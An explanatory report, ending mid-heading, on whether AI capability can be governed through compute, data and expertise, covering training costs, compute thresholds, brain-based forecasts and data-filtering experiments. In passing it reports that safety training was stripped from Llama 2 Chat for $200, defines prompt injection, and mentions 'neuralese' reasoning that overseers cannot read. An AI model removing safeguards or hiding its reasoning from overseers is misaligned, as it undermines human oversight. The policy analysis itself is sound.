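# Can gains in AI capability be controlled through data, expertise and compute?

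## What goes into an AI model and what "controllable" means

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train the network by starting with random values, running it on enormous amounts of text and other data, and adjusting the values after each batch to make the output slightly better. The finished set of numbers is the model.

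*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms (the methods) and compute (the computing work and the chips that supply it). People are the fourth input, since someone has to gather the data, devise the methods and keep the chips running.

Governments care about the inputs because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy once it leaks or its developer publishes it. Some of the inputs are much harder to copy. The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and some proposals would use controls on inputs to set the pace of AI development more generally. How far such controls can work depends on what each stage of training uses.

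### From web pages to a working model

Most leading developers publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest view comes from open projects. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published nearly everything about its latest six models, including the training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), because a router inside the network sends each token through a few of its many blocks. This design is called a mixture of experts, where the "experts" are parts of the network. The model is competitive with other strong open models at coding and office tasks but does less well at expert-level science.

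Data collection comes first. The K2 Team assembled web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. The amount of filtering required is easier to see in Olmo 3, a smaller open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. To choose the mix of topics, they trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on different mixtures and used the scores to predict which mixture would work best for the full-sized model.

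Pretraining follows, and it takes most of the compute in the final run. The network learns to predict each next token in a text, and its average prediction error (log-perplexity) falls as training proceeds. The model acquires most of its knowledge and its command of language at this stage. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, using servers that each hold eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a run is too expensive to repeat, so the team settled the main decisions beforehand by testing small models. One test led them to halve the amount of text that the network processes between adjustments to its weights.

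A shorter stage, mid-training, continues the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data: long documents, reasoning, and records of a model working through tasks with tools. It also increases the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. Ettinger and colleagues count the equivalent stage as part of pretraining.

Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work. The K2 Team made five copies of the model and trained each separately with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training shifts it towards the attempts that score well. Each copy had one subject: search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, or following instructions while admitting ignorance where appropriate. It practised in an RL environment, which is a set of tasks with tools and a scorer. The tools might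 be a search engine, a simulated customer or an isolated computer for running code. The team merged the copies by combining their weights, which took minutes, and finished with fine-tuning, which is further training on worked demonstrations. All of post-training took 13.3 days.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek instead combines its specialised copies by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a single student model that learns from the copies.

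Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its weights. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce a great many answers, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already used most AI compute.

### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, in practice a single multiplication or addition. A simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

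C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading software, briefly explains the 6. To process a token, the network multiplies each active parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4N.

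A model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 chips that each deliver an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the developer has 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second in total, and the run takes 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days. By the same formula, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a quarter as much.

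A chip's effective speed is below its theoretical maximum because it spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second per chip, or about 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which they estimate is roughly 41% of the chip's maximum. At that speed, training on their 5.5 trillion tokens should have taken about 32,500 chip-days. It took about 40,700, a quarter more, because of crashes, restarts and other engineering problems. With proportionally similar delays, the 26-day run in the example would take about a month.

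The factor of 6 is a convention. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives typical values between 5 and 8, depending on the network's design, so the total in the example could be anywhere from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This range matters when a law ties duties to a given amount of training compute.

RL compute has to be counted differently. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each token of an attempt, another to run it through a reference copy of the model, and the usual 6N to learn from it, or about 10N per token in total. This count understates how long RL occupies the hardware. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the RL used to train Olmo 3's reasoning models, whose attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating the attempts took about eight times as long as the training step that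 followed, and the chips assigned to training were idle for about three-quarters of the time.

A bigger omission is everything that happens before the final run. The 26-day example costs about $12.5 million at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions, which only five companies have been able to spend. Part of the gap arises because frontier runs, which train models at or near the highest general capability of their time, are larger than the example, but experiments also account for part of it. Of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to build Olmo 3, final runs took only 1.49 million. The other 82% went on failed runs, tests of data mixtures and searches for good settings, and this share was above 90% in every post-training stage.

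Olmo 3 is small, and the final run's share of compute could be higher or lower at a large company. Morrison and colleagues cite Denain and Wu's estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs account for 10 to 23% of research compute spending at three major AI companies. Final runs therefore seem to use a small share of compute at large companies too. An estimate based on a model's size and token count probably covers less than a quarter of the compute the developer used.

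### Kinds of data, kinds of expertise

"Data" covers very different kinds of training material. Web text is plentiful, and anyone with a crawler can collect it. It made up 76% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, while academic documents made up about 14% and code about 7%.

Tasks written by experts are at the other extreme, because they are few and each one is expensive. A chemist writes a problem, solves it, and may also draft a guide that someone else will use to grade a model's attempt. Sastry and colleagues valued the industry for human-made training data at $5 billion in 2023, but much of that work went to countries with lower wages and required no rare knowledge.

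The scorer is usually the difficult part of an RL environment. Code is easy to score automatically because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but legal memos are harder to score this way. This helps explain why developers turned to mathematics and code early, and why specialists are still useful for work that can't be scored automatically.

Synthetic data is text or tasks that a model generates for training. The K2 Team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining, and others generated tasks for RL. Making synthetic data takes little human labour but a lot of compute. Morrison and colleagues report using about 4.9 million chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate and filter data for Olmo 3. Because developers can use compute to produce data, any plan to control the two separately becomes more complicated.

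Expertise also comes in different kinds. One is AI researchers' knowledge of how to train models. They choose the network's design, the data mixture and the many settings of a training run, and occasionally find a method that changes what a given number of chips can do. The standard example is the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as had been available before. Much of the work, though, is trial and error, which uses compute to make up for missing knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of post-training is underdeveloped, so they tried four learning rates side by side, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

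Specialists in fields such as virology or contract law contribute a different kind of expertise, the ability to judge what a good answer looks like in their field. They don't need to know how a neural network works. A company could have plenty of one kind of expertise and too little of the other, and a rule aimed at virologists would not affect the methods AI researchers use.

### What makes an input controllable

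Controlling AI capability through an input works only if capability gains require that input, outsiders can see who has it or is using it, and someone can restrict access to it. These conditions must also last long enough for a rule to work.

Restricting an input can limit a capability only if the model needs that input, so need is the first thing to check. Suppose a government forbade AI companies to hire virologists to write training tasks. The ban would hold back a model's skill in virology only if the model couldn't gain that skill another way. If published papers and general training in reasoning provide most of that skill, the ban would have little effect.

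Chips are the easiest input to see. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) notes that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of them, and nobody can buy, house and power that many discreetly. An RL environment, by contrast, is software on a company's own servers and may leave no outward trace.

Access to data is hard to restrict. The K2 Team put 21.6 terabytes of training data online under licences that let anyone reuse it. One person having a copy doesn't stop others from having one, and no authority could recall all the copies. Access to chips is easier to restrict, because a chip is in one place at a time and a seller can refuse to ship it.

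Duration is a problem even for compute, because better methods and chips keep lowering the hardware and money that a given capability requires. If the compute needed for a capability fell tenfold while governments negotiated a treaty about it, the 10,000-chip run in the example would need only 1,000 chips by the time they signed.

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute largely because it can be seen and restricted. They add that computing power is easy to measure and that a handful of firms dominate the supply of advanced chips. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which Heim and colleagues themselves raise as grounds for healthy suspicion, but the advantage of chips over data on these points is hard to dispute. The claim that capability gains need more compute is more contestable. The compute behind notable models had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, which shows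 that developers found more compute worth paying for, but not how far capability would have risen without it.

### Slowing, containing and warning

A government that tries to control an input to AI may want to slow progress at the frontier, keep a given dangerous capability from spreading, or get early warning of what is coming. Debates often conflate these goals.

Pacing means slowing the developers of the most capable models. Better methods only partly undermine this aim, because the companies with the most chips can use them too and pull ahead again. Heim and colleagues argue that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably come from a few developers that compute rules can reach. They also suggest a government reserve of compute, large enough that releasing or withholding it would adjust the overall pace. A cap on compute would slow the leading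 developers but not stop them, since better methods would keep increasing what a fixed number of chips can do.

Containing a capability is harder, because the capability stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. Some capabilities never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train. At the speed in the worked example, 100 chips could deliver that in about a month. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, but a harmful specialised model of the same size would need just as little compute, and a rule strict enough to catch it would also catch a great deal of harmless research. Compute rules could therefore slow the frontier quite well but do almost nothing to contain a model like this.

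An input can give early warning even if nobody can restrict it, as long as outsiders can see it and it rises along with capability. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies can already roughly distinguish training from inference, because clusters that serve customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. Expertise might also give early warning, though it is nearly impossible to ration. For example, if a laboratory starts recruiting virologists to grade its model's answers, outsiders can infer something about its plans.

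## Three views on controlling AI through its inputs

People who write about regulating AI disagree about how much control its inputs offer. Some think governments can steer AI development by controlling compute. Others expect someone to build very capable AI with so little compute, data or specialist help that no such control could last. A third group would use compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, then judge those models by what they can do.

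### The case for controlling compute

Sastry and colleagues support their preference for compute by comparing it with the alternatives. They rate each input on how easily outsiders can detect it, restrict access to it and measure it, and on how few companies supply it. They also rate finished models, since a government might try to control those instead.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
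|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but solid evidence supports those in the compute column. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. When the paper appeared in 2024, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government that wants to influence who gets chips therefore has very few companies to deal with. It could also leave ordinary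 computing alone, because fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips.

An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A satellite photograph of the building also doesn't show which programs run there, so a government needs the owner's records to find out.

Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, as Sastry and colleagues concede. A company can keep a method secret, but once the method is published or stolen, it spreads as easily as data. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Expertise is hard to restrict because nobody has a good measure of talent, and because privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a state may control researchers.

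The case for controlling AI through compute is partly that the other inputs are worse means of control and partly that developers depend on compute. For the second point, the paper draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton. He argued that researchers who built their own knowledge into AI systems made quick gains, but then lost to simple methods that could use more computing power. Studies of "scaling laws" also support this point, showing that a language model's log-perplexity falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, data and parameters, although any one skill may improve much less smoothly.

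Governments regulate most products by punishing harmful uses, and they could do the same with AI. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to need such rules, but think they come too late for the worst risks. One copy of a model runs on little hardware, so after a leak nobody can find every copy. A model might also do serious damage inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it.

Their precedent is the control of uranium. Mines and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are long and expensive, and inspectors can watch them. Nuclear inspectors track who holds material and where it goes. They pay particular attention to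 enrichment capacity because it determines "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A register of chips would allow a similar calculation, since the number and speed of a country's chips determine how soon it could finish a training run of a given size. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while the goods on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59.

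The comparison also has weaknesses, most of which the paper points out. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports won't find them. The nuclear rules took decades and several crises to build, and North Korea got the bomb anyway, though no terrorist group has. The biggest difference is that someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium. Uranium controls are good evidence that states can count and inspect a physical input, but much weaker evidence that they can contain what people make with it.

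Sastry and colleagues don't expect compute controls to work forever. On their account, controls delay the spread of a capability but seldom prevent it. Methods improve, chips get cheaper, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, or even over gaming hardware. More and more capabilities would then be achievable with what the paper calls "ungovernable" compute. They propose using governable compute while it is still ahead, and building defences against what everyone else will be able to do later.

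Larsen and Dean (2026) also aim to gain time in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They argue that any policy that slows AI development has to cut an input or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. They list four inputs: compute for training, compute for experiments, human labour, and the labour of AI systems that do research. Their example of lost efficiency is a rule against "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. Such a rule might reduce capability somewhat, but people could still read the model's reasoning.

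This is nearly true by definition, since a developer's output depends on its inputs and how well it uses them. It is still a useful test. A company that promises to be careful but keeps the same chips, staff and methods won't slow down.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use their compute and limit the share that goes into improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and would use it to set up something more durable. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

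### The case that capability can grow without them

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, makes the most radical case against input controls in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in capability. The essay's subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an old scenario for this in which a small team with little hardware builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months.

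Byrnes accepts that large language models need enormous amounts of compute, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of AI. He believes there is a much simpler and more powerful way of learning that nobody has found yet, and that today's developers make up for not having it with hardware and engineering effort.

His evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same structure, and he regards it as one general learning algorithm that starts out more or less random. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into the human genome, which is small. Evolution also had little time between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with surviving on the savannah. If one compact design can learn all this, a computer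 could in principle run something like it.

People usually object that somebody would have found such a profitable idea by now. Byrnes grants that such late breakthroughs are rare, but they do happen, as with wheeled suitcases, which took a surprisingly long time to appear.

#### Thirty years of a brain, in FLOP

To assess how much compute a brain-like learner would need, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several kinds of estimate. One kind is based on how many operations a computer would need to imitate what the brain's cells and connections do. Another starts with the compute used by software that can already do the job of part of the brain, such as some of the work of vision, and scales it up to the whole brain.

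He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. Estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 seemed plausible to him, and he put the chance that the job takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Thirty years last about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so with his central figure a brain's total from birth to the age of thirty is:

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

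The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold. The 10,000 chips in the earlier worked example could supply this in less than three days. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about twice as much compute.

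The thirty-year total, though, ranges from about 10^22 FLOP at 10^13 FLOP per second to about 10^26 at 10^17, which is well above the EU's line. The total crosses the line at roughly 10^16 FLOP per second, which is inside the range Carlsmith finds plausible. So the calculation shows only that a human-level learner could quite possibly stay below the threshold.

Byrnes goes further and guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. This is a bold guess given the brain arithmetic. A single data-centre chip from the worked example would take about 75 years to do 10^24 FLOP, or about nine months if the brain is at the bottom of the plausible range. His claim therefore requires either a brain that does very little computing or a method that is more efficient than the brain,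 and he bases it largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

#### What the arithmetic leaves out

The more serious reply is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, having selected among nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years. The thirty-year sum includes none of that process. If AI developers had to run a search on anything like that scale, they would need far more than 10^24 FLOP.

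The small genome is a partial answer. It limits how much ready-made knowledge evolution can have passed on, which suggests that people acquire most of what they know in their own lifetimes. But its size is little guide to how hard the design was to find, because something short, like the combination of a safe, can still take a long search. Byrnes makes a similar point when he explains why nobody has discovered the method yet. He notes that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn out to be elegant and still have taken a huge effort.

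Researchers may not need to repeat evolution's search, because they can study the brain it produced. Byrnes expects that once they understand in outline how the brain works things out, they will quickly fill in the details from some 100,000 neuroscience papers. He thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years away once the new method does anything impressive. The scenario AI 2027, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

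Finding a method also takes experiments, which need compute. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a major driver of better algorithms, since it lets researchers test more designs and see effects that appear only at large scale. Most of Olmo 3's chip-hours went on work other than final runs. Carlsmith also warns that the right software may be very hard to create. Byrnes would answer that experiments need little compute if each one fits on a gaming card. That answer is consistent, but it assumes the efficient method in order to show that finding it will take little compute. Byrnes himself says that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't yet produced that method.

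#### AlphaZero and human data

There is a precedent for getting around limits on data and expertise, but not on compute. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its developers gave it the rules but no records of human games, so withholding grandmasters' games could not have held it back. It went on to beat the strongest programs of the time.

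AlphaZero did need a lot of compute. Carlsmith notes that AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, played about 5 million games of Go in training. Compute took the place of human data, so a limit on chips would still have constrained AlphaZero's development somewhat. Its games could also be scored perfectly, because the rules determine who has won. Running a company or treating a patient can't be scored this way, so generalising from board games to everything else is risky.

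Byrnes expects brain-like AI to progress in every field the way AlphaZero did in board games. AlphaZero couldn't copy human play, so it had to work its way up from random moves, but after it reached the level of a skilled player, a little more training took it far beyond. An engineer can take up industrial design without a new kind of brain, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would likewise work out a new subject for itself, without specialists to write training tasks for it.

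If he is right about this and about compute, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system, and knowing what runs in every giant data centre would help only a little. Researchers are working towards it by testing toy models and publishing the results, and he considers rules against that too unlikely to discuss. Larsen and Dean's general point would still hold, because slowing development would still mean cutting some input, but that input would be good ideas, which no government knows how to ration.

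#### Rules that have to keep growing

Falling costs make a dangerous capability harder to regulate even if no new method is discovered. Suppose the capability costs $1 billion to reach and the price falls tenfold each year. After three years it costs $1 million, and thousands of organisations can afford it. A regulator that began by overseeing a handful of companies and specialised AI chips would then have to oversee hundreds of companies, then thousands, and ordinary hardware too. Since no clear line separates AI from other software, its remit could grow to cover most of computing. A treaty between the United States and China might cover the main developers at first, but it would soon need many more members, and states have rarely given an international body the power to compel them.

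One possible solution is to regulate only the few developers at the frontier, as in pacing, and stop restricting each capability as it becomes cheap. This works less well the more the rules succeed, because if a cap holds the leaders in place, other developers catch up with the cap and the rules must cover more and more of them. The problem is much worse for an open-ended limit than for a one-year delay.

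### Compute as a first filter

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked three senior academics to advise on what to do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill, but discusses at length how a law should decide which developers it covers.

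It usually does so by picking something measurable, setting a threshold, and putting extra duties on whoever is above it. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, face closer supervision. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer, but the law needs a cutoff. The measure is usually only a stand-in for the risk, and Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose one that fits their goal.

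Company size is a poor basis for deciding which AI developers to regulate. DeepSeek was small but its models were hugely influential, and a rule based on headcount would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. The remaining options are a model's development cost, its capabilities, and how widely people use it. SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The EU and an order by President Biden, which his successor's administration rescinded, based their thresholds on compute, at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively.

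Compute has clear practical advantages as a yardstick. Reasonably authoritative ways of counting it exist. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. But Bommasani and colleagues list several reasons not to rely on it alone:

- Models that handle text, images or sound need very different amounts of compute, so one line can't suit them all.
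- Better methods lower the compute behind a given ability, and lawmakers would have to revise the line very often.
- The amount of training compute reveals nothing about who uses a model, or for what.
- Developers now spend more of their compute on inference, letting a model work longer on each answer, and a count of training compute leaves this out.
- Distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounts. If a small model learns from the output of a large one, it isn't obvious how much of the large model's compute belongs in the total.

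They conclude that a compute threshold, if a law has one at all, may work best as "an initial filter", a cheap way to find the developers who may need more scrutiny. Test results are much better suited to preventing misuse. For example, a law meant to prevent cyberattacks can use tests of whether a model is good at carrying them out.

Such a law could work in two stages. First, a developer would tell the regulator about any planned training run above the line, so the regulator would know whom to watch before the model exists. After training, independent testers would check what the model can do, and the heavier duties would depend on their results. The developer of a very large model found to be harmless would have lighter duties.

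Tests also catch changes that a compute count misses. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The modified model complied with most harmful requests, though its total training compute had barely changed.

Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious about tests than some who share their doubts about compute. They call thresholds based on test results promising, but question which tests can be trusted. They saw no settled agreement on which risks to track or how to measure them, even though government institutes in the United States and Britain had begun testing models before release and companies had written their own safety frameworks. They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them. An earlier AI rule in New York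 allowed this, and many companies then failed to comply.

Timing is a harder problem, because test results come only after training and the number of users is known only after release. By then it is too late for the developer to choose different training data. It may also be too late to prevent the model from being stolen, which is why supporters of compute controls want to act earlier. Byrnes raises a different problem. He expects future systems to keep learning after training ends, so a model could lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it on its own the following week.

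If a brain-like learner needs only 10^24 FLOP, a rule that requires testing only above 10^25 FLOP will miss it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that under the EU's AI Act, the regulator may also consider a model's size, data, test results and reach, for instance whether it has 10,000 registered business users, and that a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold. These provisions help with a model that people have noticed, but do little about one that a small group has trained in private.

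### Where the disagreement is about facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power a government should have over computing, but much of it is about questions that evidence can answer. The simplest is whether a model needs data and experts from a field to become good at it. AlphaZero needed neither for board games. If the same holds in biology or law, restricting specialist data and labour will achieve little, and control will depend more on compute.

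Then it matters how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it halves every few years, a threshold can stay useful for a long time with occasional revision, but if it falls tenfold a year, a law may be out of date before it takes effect. Past trends can't settle the argument with Byrnes, however, because he predicts a break in the trend. In a note added in July 2026, he says that the steady gains in language models, so far as they are real, come from features that brain-like AI wouldn't share.

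A filter also depends on whether regulators can predict a jump in capability from training. If abilities track compute or log-perplexity, regulators can set a threshold in advance and expect most dangerous models to exceed it. If a skill can appear abruptly, or come from a change after pretraining that takes little compute, they need to test early and keep testing.

The American restrictions on chip sales to China are the closest thing to an experiment on whether withholding compute works. If Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier, it matters whether they did so with better methods, by distilling American models, or with chips they obtained despite the restrictions. Only success through better methods would show that developers can do without the compute, and success with restricted chips would be a failure of enforcement.

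AI systems that do research could make AI progress easier or harder to control through compute. They run on chips, so replacing human researchers with them would make research depend more on compute, which governments can control far more easily than labour. But if these systems find methods that save more compute than they use, governments will be less and less able to judge what developers can do by counting chips.

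Finally, both a cap and a filter require someone outside the company to know what its chips are doing. Outsiders can easily see a large building and its power line, but it is much harder to tell whether the chips inside are serving customers, testing a new method or training a successor model. A rule that treats these uses differently therefore depends on accurate records of how the chips are used.

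## Do skills in a field need data and experts from that field?

Developers pretrain language models on what specialists and others have written about a subject, and may also have specialists write or grade tasks for post-training. A model could need the text but not the tasks, so each requires separate evidence. AlphaZero learned board games without either, but few subjects are as easy to score.

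### Learning from a scorer

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the developer gives the model a series of tasks, such as maths problems with known answers, and the model makes perhaps 16 attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A scorer, often just a few lines of code, compares each final answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely.

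DeepSeek uses a simple formula to decide how hard to push on each attempt:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The scorer doesn't identify what went wrong or show a better method, so the model is free to find methods nobody taught it. But if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will get at least one of 16 attempts right in 81% of cases (1 − 0.9^16). If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, the figure is 1.6%, and almost all the compute is wasted. The model therefore needs some initial ability, or a series of easier tasks leading up to the hard one.

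A specialist may write the task, work out the answer or design the scorer, but nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. Specialists also contribute unpaid, because they wrote many of the papers and textbooks that gave the model its starting ability.

### What the spending shows

AI companies think specialists are worth paying for. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, their spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for compute. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Neither figure separates specialists' pay from the cost of software.

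Companies also make a lot of data themselves. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute, which would add billions to what each company spends.

Companies can't always hire the experts they need, even when they have the money. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments for several leading developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The tasks have to come from people who are good at such attacks, and McIntyre says the supply of these people is limited. He warns that companies will "just produce slop" if they rush.

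The spending is good evidence that specialist tasks are currently the quickest or cheapest way to gain some skills, but weaker evidence that they are the only way. A company that wants law firms as customers will pay for legal tasks that make its product reliable six months sooner, even if next year's model would have been reliable without them. In that case, banning such purchases might delay the company by six months. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a finished environment is software that a vendor can resell, including to developers further behind.

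### Removing a subject from pretraining

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a field's text is to train one from scratch without that text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model.

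The filter began with a list of warning terms. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a small model to select which suspicious documents from the last stage of training to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute. All the models saw the same number of tokens, so a filtered model couldn't score lower just because it had trained for less time.

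O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they had the model judge each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering did not seem to reduce their general knowledge, everyday reasoning or reading comprehension.

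In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that larger models were less able than smaller ones to work out missing material from neighbouring subjects, across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medicine from the training data, as a safe substitute for something dangerous, and tried to keep biology. Their best filter blanked out individual medical words and phrases rather than dropping whole documents. Small traces of a subject can matter. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

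Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and lost no measurable skill in other subjects. They also calculated that an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less compute to predict medical text equally well. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, training the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a 7,000th of that is 5.6 × 10^16. One chip from the earlier worked example could do that in a little over two minutes.

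The factor of 7,000 is uncertain. The models spanned a roughly hundredfold range in compute, so the figure seems to depend on extending a trend line past the smallest of them. The direction of the effect is clearer, since the gap grew with each increase in model size. Dropping whole documents had a much weaker effect, a factor of about 30 for the largest model.

An experiment at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized model. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above the 25% expected from guessing. General knowledge, prose and code didn't get significantly worse, while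 the results in maths varied with the strictness of the filter. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the experiment couldn't have shown a large loss.

Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier that was best at sorting artificial examples made results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data. Developers who have to filter out a subject may therefore not know whether they have succeeded until they have trained the model.

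#### Leaving viruses out of a DNA model

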